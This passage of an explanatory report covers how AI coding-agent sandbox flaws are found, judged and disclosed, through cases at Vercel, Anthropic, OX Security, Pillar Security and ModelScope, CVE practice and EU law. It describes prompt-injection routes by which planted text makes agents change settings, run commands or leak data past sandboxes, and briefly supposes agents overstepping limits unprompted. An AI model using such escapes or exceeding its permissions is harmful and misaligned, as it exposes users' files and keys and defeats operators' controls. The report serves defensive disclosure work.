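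Rewards started at $1,000 and went up to $5,000 for a low-severity finding, $10,000 for a medium one, $25,000 for a high one and $50,000 for a critical one. The $50,000 maximum was for a vulnerability that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Vercel set aside $1 million and would have closed the challenge early if the money had run out.

Participants had to submit their reports through HackerOne, but Vercel set the reward for each one according to the greatest impact the finder could demonstrate. Vercel paid once for each root cause, so finders couldn't collect several rewards for one programming mistake. It also published a list of known duplicates. Finders had to demonstrate a flaw, not just argue from the code that it existed, because Vercel needed "to see the boundary break". This rule makes false reports much easier to reject, but it can also exclude finders who have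 correctly identified a weakness and can't yet build an exploit.

Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the most serious flaw, the only critical finding in Vercel's final tally. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo says his team discovered the underlying weakness within three days using an experimental automated research system. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Rauch confirmed the flaw on 3 October, and cites another news outlet's figure of $50,000 for the reward. According to Blanco (2026), the team published the technical details in *PwnEscape* on 15 October.

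The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that code in a live Vercel sandbox could read the host machine's memory. This is serious because a host that serves several customers may hold data belonging to any of them. The researchers showed that they could also run code on a host, but only in their own laboratory, which doesn't prove that anyone could have taken full control of Vercel's servers.

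Rauch had attributed the flaw to KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, but Yibelo traced it to Linux's networking code on the host. The flaw was outside Vercel's own code and also affected other providers, whom Vercel helped to notify. Vercel had defined success as crossing a boundary, so Yibelo's team could report the flaw before anyone knew whose code had to change. If the challenge had covered only mistakes in Vercel's own programs, the team might have had nothing to claim.

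Yibelo says that Vercel's sandbox was hardened beyond normal industry standards and praises the company's response. He had just won its largest reward and works for a company that sells security testing, so his assessment isn't independent. Still, the flaw was in Linux, which supports his claim that Vercel hadn't simply configured its sandbox badly.

In Vercel's own earlier test, a model had failed to escape the sandbox. Vercel's *Everything hackable will get hacked* identifies the model as Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. The kernel flaw was almost certainly there at the time, so the model's failure was weak evidence that the sandbox was secure.

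### A flaw published after the challenge

On 12 October, six weeks after the challenge closed, the security company AIR published another flaw in Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an agent could get past the network filter by sending sensitive data to an unapproved destination through an approved server, so the filter detected only permitted traffic. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, said that Vercel didn't yet know how to fix the flaw and needed time to find a patch.

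The flaw appears to fall within the challenge's published scope. Vercel invited participants to defeat the firewall without leaving the virtual machine, and gave "exfiltrating data" as an example. It listed data theft separately from reaching an unauthorised destination, so a finder could reasonably expect the challenge to cover this flaw, even though the sandbox had contacted only a server the customer had approved.

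AIR may not have entered the challenge. Neither Vercel's announcement nor Smalley's article says that AIR submitted the flaw during the two weeks, or that Vercel accepted or rejected it. Even a flaw within scope could have earned nothing if it matched an entry on the list of known duplicates.

Hoffman thought the flaw had existed for a long time, so it was probably there in August. If so, either no participant reported it, or someone did and Vercel still hadn't fixed it by October. Either way, customers couldn't treat the end of the challenge as proof that the network boundary held. Yibelo's team says it also submitted a separate network escape, which may have used the same flaw or a different one.

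The challenge's scope had limits too. Earlier in August, Vercel had patched a flaw in the software that links coding agents to its sandbox, as Firerun reported. The flaw let code in the sandbox make the agent's tools act without any request from the model. This software doesn't fit clearly into either boundary Vercel asked people to attack, so even a perfect result in the challenge would have shown little about its security.

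A valid bounty report proves that the tested version had a flaw, but a lack of reports is much harder to interpret because people who find nothing usually don't say how long they searched. The organiser could help by publishing how many people took part, which components they examined and how long they spent, though this information would depend on what participants were willing to share.

An unclaimed reward suggests that finding a flaw costs more than the reward only if enough capable people knew about the offer, had time to try and couldn't sell the flaw for more elsewhere. Two weeks is a short time for difficult research, and a criminal or a government could pay far more than $50,000 for an escape that works against several cloud companies.

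### When too many reports arrive

The main limit on a bug bounty can become the number of reports that people have time to assess. AI tools make it easy to search for flaws and to write convincing reports about them. Such reports have become more accurate, as ISRG observed, but their volume is still a problem. The 372 reports on radare2 all went to one maintainer.

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports in a year, each takes 45 minutes to assess, and 40 are valid. Assessment takes 750 hours, or about 19 hours per valid report. The next year, AI tools help finders submit 3,000 reports, of which 60 are valid. Assessment now takes 2,250 hours, or 37.5 hours per valid report. The programme has found 20 more vulnerabilities than the year before, but assessing the extra 2,000 reports took 1,500 hours, or 75 hours for each additional vulnerability.

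Now suppose the programme requires a working demonstration, and 2,400 of the 3,000 reports lack one. If staff can reject each of these in five minutes, they spend 200 hours on rejections and 450 hours reviewing the other 600 reports. Suppose also that the rule excludes ten of the 60 valid reports because their finders couldn't build a demonstration.

| Programme | Reports | Valid reports accepted | Hours of assessment | Hours per valid report |
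| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 1,000 | 40 | 750 | 18.75 |
| More reports | 3,000 | 60 | 2,250 | 37.5 |
| More reports, demonstration required | 3,000 | 50 | 650 | 13 |

The demonstration rule saves staff 1,600 hours but leaves ten real flaws unfixed. Whether the rule is a good idea depends on how serious those flaws are and what staff do with the time. A vendor could exempt finders with a good record, or flaws in the component that enforces the sandbox.

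Programmes have tried several ways to reduce the load. Piao and colleagues found two vendors that addressed finders' use of AI, for example by requiring them to disclose it. Knowing that a finder used AI may help a vendor study where its reports come from, but it doesn't show whether a report is correct. OpenAI's quality bonus is more useful because it rewards a reliable demonstration, however the finder produced it. Such a demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see its impact.

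Google has gone further. SecurityWeek reports that it has temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward programme and is restructuring its bounty rewards to focus on complex memory-safety vulnerabilities. Both measures should leave its staff with fewer reports to judge. But during the pause, someone who finds a serious flaw has one fewer place to report it, while attackers keep searching.

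Vendors can also run the AI tools themselves. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, according to Pogorelec, and OpenAI is planning a security sprint with researchers from the company Cathedral. An outsider who runs the same model on the same code is likely to report something OpenAI already knows, so a bounty program should specify in its rules how it treats duplicates. It gets more from outsiders with a different method or an unusual idea.

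AI could also shorten the assessment, but a report about prompt injection normally contains the text that hijacks an agent. If the vendor has an AI agent assess the report, the agent may follow the instructions in that text, and a malicious sender could write them to target the assessing agent. That agent should therefore work in its own sandbox, without access to other reports or the power to approve payments.

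A bounty platform's staff can check whether a report's demonstration runs and whether somebody has already reported the same flaw, but they may not know whether the vendor meant an agent to have a particular permission, or whether a failure came from the model or the software around it. Someone who knows the product has to settle those questions, and the programme should send that person only the reports that have passed the basic checks.

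A vendor can spread this work out by combining a standing bounty with short campaigns. The standing bounty lets finders report a flaw whenever they discover it. Campaigns focus testing on one component, as Vercel's did, and the vendor can schedule extra staff for them. OpenAI now plans bonuses for people who test newly launched features. Testing at launch suits agents because a new tool or connection can open a way around a sandbox even if the sandbox's code hasn't changed.

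## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability, and how serious it is

When a finder shows that an agent did something surprising, the vendor must decide whether its software should have prevented it. If so, the vendor should fix the software and probably warn users. If not, the vendor can reject the report as a by-design finding, a reported weakness that the vendor says is intended behaviour.

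The vendor can decide in five steps:

1. Identify the security rule that the software should enforce.
2. Check whether the software failed to enforce it.
3. Work out who could cause the failure, and what they would need first.
4. Work out what harm could follow.
5. Decide whose code has to change.

Whether a finding is a vulnerability, and how serious it is, are questions more open to argument for control software than for an online shop, where the answers are often obvious. No shop intends to let one customer read another's orders, for example. But suppose a vendor says its coding agent can write only inside the project folder. The agent writes a file there, and a program outside the sandbox later trusts the file and does something the agent wasn't allowed to do.

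The vendor can say the rule held, because the agent never wrote outside the folder. The finder can reply that users took the rule to mean the agent couldn't affect the rest of their computer. Even if both agree the sandbox failed, they may disagree about who could have caused it. An outsider might first have to persuade the user to open a malicious project, which the vendor may regard as the user's mistake. The harm depends on whether the computer holds valuable keys or is a disposable virtual machine, which the vendor doesn't know. The sandbox's programmers and the makers of the outside program may each expect the other to fix the problem.

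The third step decided a dispute over Claude Cowork. On 20 March 2026 the security company Armadin reported flaws that let commands escape Cowork's isolation and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic replied four days later that this wasn't a security issue, because the attacker would already have to be running code on the host computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). That is a good answer if the concern is theft of the user's files, which such an attacker could probably reach anyway, but it is less reassuring for a company that relies on the network restrictions to limit what its employees' agents can contact.

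### OX Security's report on MCP

In one method, called stdio, the agent's software starts a connector on the user's own computer by running a command from its settings. Anthropic, which created MCP, published software development kits (SDKs) to handle this launch. Other developers build this ready-made code into their products.

In April 2026 OX Security described the arrangement as a critical flaw. The kits run any command they receive without checking it, even one that doesn't start a connector. This is harmless if the developer wrote the command, but some products let outsiders change the settings, directly or through text an agent reads, and those outsiders can then run commands on the machine. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company ran commands on six live platforms and counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible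 servers. The 200,000 in the title is an upper estimate.

OX Security asked Anthropic to change the kits. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* suggests that developers set a list of permitted commands in advance, or switch on a "dangerous mode" before their product accepts any others. Anthropic declined. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that promotes its author's own security tool, quotes Anthropic's reply: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, likewise told OX Security that application developers were responsible for checking untrusted input.

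The Model Context Protocol project explains this position on its security page, saying that a malicious connector can already run code because somebody chose to launch it, and that the stdio method "is not a sandbox". It does accept reports of sandbox escapes. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team maintains an MCP connector, found OX Security's report worth reading but thought the headline suggested a broader problem than the one described, in which untrusted settings reach the launch command.

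OX Security's best evidence against leaving the problem to developers comes from Flowise, a tool for building agents. Flowise's programmers knew about the risk and allowed only certain commands, but OX Security got past their filter in one step. One of OX Security's own remedies, a list of permitted commands inside the kits, could fail in the same way unless it also controlled the options passed to each command. However, SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's installation withstood the tests, so a developer can guard against the problem.

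Downstream repairs have been uneven. SecurityWeek reported that the disclosures had led to more than ten patched vulnerabilities, but only three of the ten affected products in OX Security's own table are marked "patched".

Anthropic is probably right that the kits themselves have no vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't promise that the kits will contain the program they launch, so running a command breaks no rule they enforce. The vulnerability is in the products that let strangers choose the command. But OX Security is right that a safer default would have kept many developers from making this mistake. After the first report, Anthropic changed its guidance to advise developers to use stdio connectors "with caution".

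### When "by design" is a fair answer

Some software is useful because it does dangerous things on request. A terminal will delete a user's files if the user types the right command, and nobody calls this a vulnerability. Similarly, someone who installs a connector has chosen to trust whoever wrote it. A vendor that treated every betrayal of this trust as a defect in its own product would have to restrict what connectors can do. According to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, flexibility was the core of the vendors' argument in the MCP dispute.

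The argument assumes that somebody made an informed choice. Cursor told OX Security that its behaviour was by design because the user must accept any change to the connector settings. Cursor's users had therefore seen a prompt, though they may not have read it closely. In Windsurf, a rival coding tool, planted text could get the agent to change those settings and run a command without any action from the user, so Windsurf's users hadn't chosen to trust anything.

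Defaults also spread to the software built on them. Anthropic left the checking to developers who use its kits, LangChain left it to developers who use its framework, and some of those developers leave it to users. Each decision may be reasonable, but the risk often ends up with the person least able to judge it. Cantina, a security company, points out that the MCP project's guidance treats setting up a local connector as a risk that calls for explicit consent and a sandbox. But the kits launch the connector without providing either. The *Security Policy* for MCP's example connectors rules out vulnerability reports about them because they are for teaching, but developers who copy an example into a product also copy any flaws in it.

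Developers are becoming responsible for more of this work. MCP's maintainers released a major revision in July 2026. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the computers at each end of a connection.

A vendor can more easily defend ruling that a finding is by design if it stated the limit before anyone reported it, in a place where the people at risk would see it. DeepSeek's manual did this for reads and network access, so a finder who showed that an agent could read a private file would have told users nothing new. A vendor that first describes a limit in its reply to a finder has a weaker case, because users may have relied on a protection they reasonably thought they had.

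### Pillar Security's seven findings

In July 2026 Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published seven findings about four coding tools. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that the agent usually stayed inside its sandbox but wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran or relied on. According to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, Pillar Security therefore considers the problem to be misplaced trust more than a classic sandbox escape.

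The table shows how the vendors had responded by the time of publication.

| Product | Component affected | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | Python extension | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | Git integration | Fixed, CVE pending |
| Cursor | Settings for automatic commands | Fixed, with a CVE |
| OpenAI's Codex | List of commands considered safe | Fixed, CVE pending, bounty paid for a high-severity bug |
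| Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI | Access to a privileged background program | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Google's Antigravity | Operating-system sandbox rules | Accepted as valid but downgraded |
| Google's Antigravity | Settings for automatic tasks | Accepted as valid but downgraded |

Cursor's makers evidently accepted that a sandbox should protect the computer, and that they had to change their own product even if another program did the damage. They could have called the findings intended behavior, since the agent had often written only where it was allowed to and the outside programs had worked the same way for years. But Cohen and colleagues argue that those programs were built on the assumption that a person had written the project's settings, which fails when an agent can write them.

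Google also accepted that its two findings were real and praised the quality of the reports, but it downgraded the findings because it thought they would be difficult to exploit. For the flaw in the sandbox rules, it said an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched while Google downgraded its two findings and moved on. Google makes two of the four tools, so the three vendors that patched must include Google.

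In both Cursor and Antigravity, the agent could write project settings that later caused a command to run outside the sandbox. Cursor's makers issued a fix and a CVE, whereas Google lowered the severity of the Antigravity finding. The details may justify some of the difference. But programmers routinely open unfamiliar repositories, so the need to trust one is a weak reason to consider an attack difficult. And an agent that oversteps its limits unprompted wouldn't need to deceive anyone into trusting a repository.

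Pillar Security benefits if customers conclude that sandboxes aren't enough, but the vendors' fixes, and OpenAI's payment, are good evidence that the flaws mattered.

### Scoring a sandbox flaw

A flaw's score under CVSS, the standard severity formula, can depend a lot on whether an attack requires the user to do something. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains CVSS. The current version is 4.0, but version 3.1 is still common and simple enough to work through by hand.

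Take a generic flaw that lets code in an agent's sandbox gain full control of the computer. The scorer picks an option for each of eight properties, and FIRST has given each option a fixed weight. Suppose the scorer decides that:

- the hostile code runs locally (0.55);
- the attack has no special difficulties (0.77);
- the attacker needs no account (0.85);
- the attacker can read everything, change everything and shut the computer down (0.56 each);
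- the damage extends beyond the sandbox, which selects a version of the formula with higher scores.

The three kinds of damage combine into

*D* = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ ≈ 0.915

and the impact is

7.52 × (*D* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*D* − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 6.05

The ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *u*, where *u* is 0.85 if the user doesn't have to do anything and 0.62 if they do. That gives about 2.52 or 1.83. To get the score, the scorer adds the impact to the ease of attack, multiplies by 1.08 and rounds up to one decimal place:

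- **No user action:** 1.08 × (6.05 + 2.52) ≈ 9.25, so the score is 9.3, or "critical".
- **User action required:** 1.08 × (6.05 + 1.83) ≈ 8.51, so the score is 8.6, or "high".

With an agent, it isn't clear what counts as a user action. The user may have to accept a change or mark a project as trusted, or may only have asked the agent to fix a bug. If the user has handed approvals to an automatic classifier, no person acts when approval is needed, and the flaw's score could rise from 8.6 to 9.3. Scorers can also disagree about the attacker's location. If they treat the attack as remote because the planted text came from the internet, the 8.6 becomes 9.6 and the 9.3 becomes 10.0, both of which are critical.

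A required click can matter much more than a 0.7-point difference in severity score. According to OX Security, Windsurf was the only coding tool it tested in which the attack needed no user action, and that flaw received a CVE with a "critical" rating. Cursor cited the user's click as a reason to consider its own tool's behaviour intended.

The score reflects little of how often an attack works. If planted text works on the model only occasionally, a scorer can change the difficulty from low to high, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1. But those are the only two settings for difficulty, so the score is the same whether the attack succeeds once in ten attempts or once in a thousand. The score is also based on an attacker exploiting the flaw, although an agent might use it to finish its task without being attacked.

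These are base scores, which don't account for a particular user's circumstances. The standard has optional adjustments that do, but published scores often leave them out. An operator who runs the agent in a disposable virtual machine with no keys can reasonably treat the flaw as less urgent than 9.3 suggests, but one who leaves the agent running unattended on a machine that holds a company's passwords should act right away.

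### Silent patches in Claude Code

When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, it said that network isolation "ensures that Claude can only connect to approved servers". Two flaws broke this rule, so there was never much doubt that they were vulnerabilities. The security researcher Aonan Guan and Anthropic disagree about what users should have been told.

The first flaw caused a setting that should have blocked all outgoing traffic to allow all of it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, another researcher reported the flaw, and Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025, 37 days after the sandbox became generally available. Anthropic's advisory and CVE named only sandbox-runtime, the library that provides Claude Code's sandbox. Guan objected that teams using the affected setting "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off".

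Guan found the second flaw, which let connections reach servers the user hadn't approved. An attacker who combined it with prompt injection could have stolen keys and other data. Guan reported it through Anthropic's bug bounty on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate. The company told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found the flaw, published the corrected code on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. By that account, the flaw had been in the generally available product for 162 days. Anthropic didn't assign a CVE or mention the flaw in its release notes.

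If Anthropic's dates are right, it was justified in treating Guan's report as a duplicate. But users of the affected versions were equally exposed whoever found the flaw, so the dates don't explain why they got no advisory. Publishing the corrected code gave them little warning, because few users of a coding tool read the change history of a library inside it. Attackers looking for flaws have a good reason to read it. An advisory could also have settled whether the flaw was fixed in version 2.1.90, as Guan says, or two versions earlier, as Anthropic says.

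In Anthropic's favour, Claude Code normally updates itself, so many users probably received the fix without doing anything. But an update protects only later sessions. Someone who had let the agent read confidential files during those five months might have wanted to check old network logs and replace any exposed keys. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, a notice from a Thai computer emergency response team, repeated the dates and advised users to update, but it appeared only after the news had come out.

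Guan also argues that a broken sandbox is worse than none, because people rely on it. This is true for users who would otherwise have kept private files away from the agent or checked its commands more carefully. The sandbox replaced most permission prompts, so its users lost many chances to refuse a command and relied on a network barrier that had a hole in it. The argument is weaker for someone who would have approved nearly everything anyway, because they lost little by using the sandbox and its separate limits on files may still have helped.

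Anthropic has been more open about its designs in general. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the company's account of its sandboxes, *How we contain Claude across products*, "fantastic". Such an account helps readers judge how well Anthropic designs its sandboxes, but users also need to know whether the version they ran last winter had a security flaw.

### Who assigns a CVE

Only a CVE Numbering Authority can assign a CVE, and each authority has its own area of responsibility. Many vendors are authorities for their own products. GitHub assigns CVEs for open-source projects, including MCP's official kits, when their maintainers ask, and MITRE can assign one if no other authority covers a product. A finder can sometimes get a CVE without the vendor's cooperation. VulnCheck, for example, assigned the CVE for the DeepSeek Harness flaw.

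A vendor that assigns CVEs for its own products has a conflict of interest, since each CVE is a public admission that its product had a flaw. Finders can dispute a refusal through the CVE programme, but the vendor's written policy usually determines the outcome. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes if outsiders report them and they are both exploitable and important. It generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers, and never to misconfigurations or to fixes that only strengthen an extra layer of defence.

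Excluding server flaws makes sense if a CVE is meant to tell people what to update. A flaw in the copy of Codex on a developer's laptop can get a CVE, because the developer may have to install the fix. If OpenAI repairs the same flaw in a hosted sandbox, customers have nothing to install, but their data may already have leaked, and they would have to learn about that some other way.

The policy covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's normal internal security work. If Anthropic had followed the same rule, it would not have had to assign a CVE to the flaw it says it found before Guan did. Such a rule gives outside finders public credit, but it makes the CVE list a poor record of a product's past weaknesses.

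OpenAI also excludes model safety problems, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses". One practical reason to exclude them is that a CVE works best when a vendor can say which versions are affected and which one is fixed. A model that follows planted text in 5% of runs may still do so in 2% after retraining, so no version is clearly the fixed one. But many attacks on agents need both a model that can be manipulated and a weak permission check. A flaw in the check can get a CVE even if the model's behavior can't, so a finder is more likely to get one if the report shows which check should have stopped the action.

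Even when an authority assigns a CVE, the right people may not see it. The record for the first Claude Code flaw is for the library that contained the faulty code. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* lists that library and the version that fixed it. This alerts developers who use the library in other products. But an administrator who searches for "Claude Code" may find nothing, and an automatic scanner will miss the flaw if it recognises the product but not the library bundled with it.

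Anthropic has had a CVE issued for Claude Code itself. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) describes an allowlist so broad that the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. The faulty rule was part of the product, so there was no question about which name to use.

In the MCP dispute, products built on Anthropic's software development kits received CVEs, but the kits themselves didn't, because their maintainers regard the behaviour as intended. A developer who checks the kits for known vulnerabilities before building a product with them therefore won't find a warning about this danger.

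A single CVE record can name several affected products, so a flaw in a shared library doesn't need a separate CVE for each one. Separate CVEs would make one mistake look like many. For the first Claude Code flaw, Anthropic could have listed both the library and Claude Code in one record, with the fixed version of each, and added a line to Claude Code's release notes.

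## Reporting a flaw to everyone who has to act on it

A CVE record warns people only once it is public. Before then, the finder has to reach whoever can fix the flaw. For an AI agent, that may mean contacting several organisations: the company that trains the model, the company that makes the agent tool, any volunteers who maintain a library inside it, the cloud company that runs the servers and the business that deploys the agent.

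### Following one flaw through a shared library

Suppose an open-source library compares an agent's network requests with the operator's allowlist, and a flaw lets some forbidden requests through. A coding agent includes the library, a cloud company hosts that agent, and a hospital uses the hosted agent to maintain its booking software. The flaw passes down this chain:

library → agent tool → cloud host → hospital

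The model's developer stands beside the chain, since its model decides which requests the agent attempts.

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Library's maintainers | Correct the check and release a new version | Make anyone install it |
| Maker of the agent tool | Ship the corrected library, or turn off the affected feature | Fix rival tools that use the same library |
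| Cloud host | Update its servers, block traffic outside the sandbox, search its logs | Update copies on other people's machines |
| Hospital | Take keys away from the agent, replace any that leaked | Repair the hosted software |
| Model developer | Train the model to resist planted text | Make the allowlist work |

If a finder tells only the maintainers, they may fix the code while the hospital's agent keeps running the old version. The hospital could revoke the agent's keys the same day, without waiting for a fix, but the finder probably doesn't know that the hospital uses the library. The tool's maker and the cloud host know more about their customers, so they have to pass the warning on.

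A flaw in a shared protocol can spread further, because many teams write their own software to follow the protocol. If the maintainers of the shared part regard its behaviour as intended, as Anthropic did with its MCP kits, the finder has to contact the developers of each affected product separately. OX Security made more than 30 separate disclosures but counted over 200 affected open-source projects, so even if each disclosure went to a different project, it did not directly notify the maintainers of most of them.

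OX Security's table marks six of the ten affected products as "reported" and one as "warning". Two unrelated products have the same CVE number, probably a clerical error, which is easy to make with so many cases open. The company also got a harmless test connector into nine of eleven public MCP directories, so the people who run those directories needed a warning too. A finder working alone, without a security company's staff, may well stop after the first report.

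### One form for many recipients

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

Only three of the 12 systems let finders stay anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some way to share or coordinate reports with other organisations. These figures describe the systems' rules, and practice may be less open. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

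The forms also ranged in length from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how the finder had accessed the model, for example through a website or inside another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. Only Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's forms asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for setting priorities.

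FLARE-AI, the group's own form, opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A "yes" to the third question ends the ordinary process and displays guidance on where to report such material, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The first two answers determine which questions come next. A finder must fill in six fields and may fill in up to 30. The form then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. If the finder names a model in the report, the system adds its developer and other interested parties to the list.

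The design grew out of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre. The paper called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, and shared infrastructure to distribute reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI provides a form and a distribution system and accepts every kind of flaw, but a developer that receives a report can still decide it is out of scope.

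The form would save OX Security a lot of typing, but it would help less with the flawed library, because the finder would still have to work out which products include it. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through a supply chain to future work. They tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had already found. They haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also consulted mainly North American and European organisations, which is a drawback because some widely used agent software, such as DeepSeek Harness, comes from China.

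### A coordinator between the finder and the vendors

A finder can also hand over much of this work to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the Carnegie Mellon group founded after the Morris worm. It doesn't sell the affected products or compete with their makers. It recommends that finders first try in good faith to work with the vendor themselves, and it may decline a case if the flaw is minor or CERT/CC has little to contribute.

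If CERT/CC accepts a case, it checks the report and tries to contact the vendor, as its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains. When a flaw affects several vendors, they can discuss it with the finder in a shared online workspace called VINCE, so the finder doesn't have to relay messages between them. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor, though it will negotiate. Before publishing, it sends a draft to the finder, the vendor and any downstream vendors. CERT/CC makes the final decision about what appears on its site, so finders give up some control.

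FLARE-AI can send reports directly to VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC and the university's AI incident team review these reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

A coordinator can't make a vendor respond. MS-Agent is ModelScope's framework for building AI agents, and ModelScope is a Chinese platform for AI models. MS-Agent had a filter to stop agents from running dangerous commands, but text planted in material the agent read could get commands past the filter. An attacker could then do anything on the computer that the agent had permission to do. Itamar Yochpaz reported the flaw, which became CVE-2026-2256. *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) records that CERT/CC, the coordinator, notified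 ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and received neither a statement nor a patch. CERT/CC published the notice on 2 March, 46 days later.

CERT/CC had no fix to recommend, so it told operators to use MS-Agent only with content they trusted or had checked, run it in a sandbox and give it as few permissions as possible. It also suggested replacing the code's list of forbidden commands with a list of allowed ones, because attackers can often disguise a forbidden command.

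Operators can follow this advice without waiting for ModelScope, but people use the agent to read documents and code from elsewhere, so keeping it away from untrusted content severely limits its use. CERT/CC also doesn't know who runs MS-Agent, so it relies on operators seeing the notice. ModelScope can still respond, because CERT/CC adds vendors' statements word for word even after publication.

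### What to put in a report

A good report lets each recipient reproduce the failure and see which part they need to fix. The following example, whose details are invented, shows what a report on the flawed library might contain.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Component | The library's allowlist check |
| Versions | Fails in 2.3 and 2.4; earlier versions not tested |
| Product | Agent tool 5.1, command-line edition, on Linux |
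| Model | Name and exact version, reached through the developer's servers |
| Settings | Sandbox on, default permissions, one address on the allowlist |
| Success rate | Request sent directly: 20 of 20. Agent reads planted text: 6 of 40 |
| Consequence | A test file reached an address that wasn't on the allowlist |
| Suggested fix | Refuse any request the check can't clearly match to an approved address |
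| Temporary protection | Block outgoing traffic with a separate firewall |
| Who knows | Library's maintainers and tool's maker; not public |

Combining the two success rates into one figure would hide what each recipient needs to know. The first rate shows the maintainers that the check fails every time and that they can reproduce the fault without a model. The second shows the model's developer that the model followed the planted text in 15% of runs.

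Version numbers let operators check whether their software has the flaw. CERT/CC's notice on MS-Agent doesn't give any, but the CVE record does. It lists version 1.6.0rc1 and all earlier versions, according to VPN Central's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands*.

The finder should leave users' data and working passwords or keys out of the report. Each recipient may copy the report into an email system and a bug tracker, and a secret could leak from any copy. A decoy file proves the flaw just as well. If a test exposes a real key, the finder can report its owner and purpose, but not the key itself, so that the owner can cancel it. Finders should also check screenshots and logs for secrets and users' data, since an agent's log may contain everything the agent read.

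### Reports the law requires

People outside a company who find a flaw can usually choose whether to report it, but two European laws impose reporting duties on companies. The first is the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026 and apply to manufacturers of connected hardware and software available in the EU. *Get Ready*, a law firm's guide (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), explains that the rules cover free products, products released before the rules began, and cloud services that a product needs to work. The rules would probably cover a coding agent that people install on their computers.

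A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident that affects the product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report by a later deadline. It files these through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the incident-response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and that team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users how to protect themselves, but there is no fixed deadline for doing so.

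A finder's private demonstration doesn't by itself start the 24-hour reporting deadline, because nobody has attacked a user. It is less clear whether the deadline applies when an agent exploits a flaw on its own, because the reporting form has a space for the "malicious actor", if known, and there may not be one. But an agent that disabled a product's protections could have caused a severe incident, which the manufacturer would have to report.

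From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in someone else's component will also have to tell the component's maintainer and share any patch it has written. In the library example, the agent tool's maker would have to report the flaw to the library's maintainer. Organisations that support open-source projects will also have reporting duties, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page indicates these don't apply yet.

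Article 73 of the second law, the AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by existing product-safety laws.

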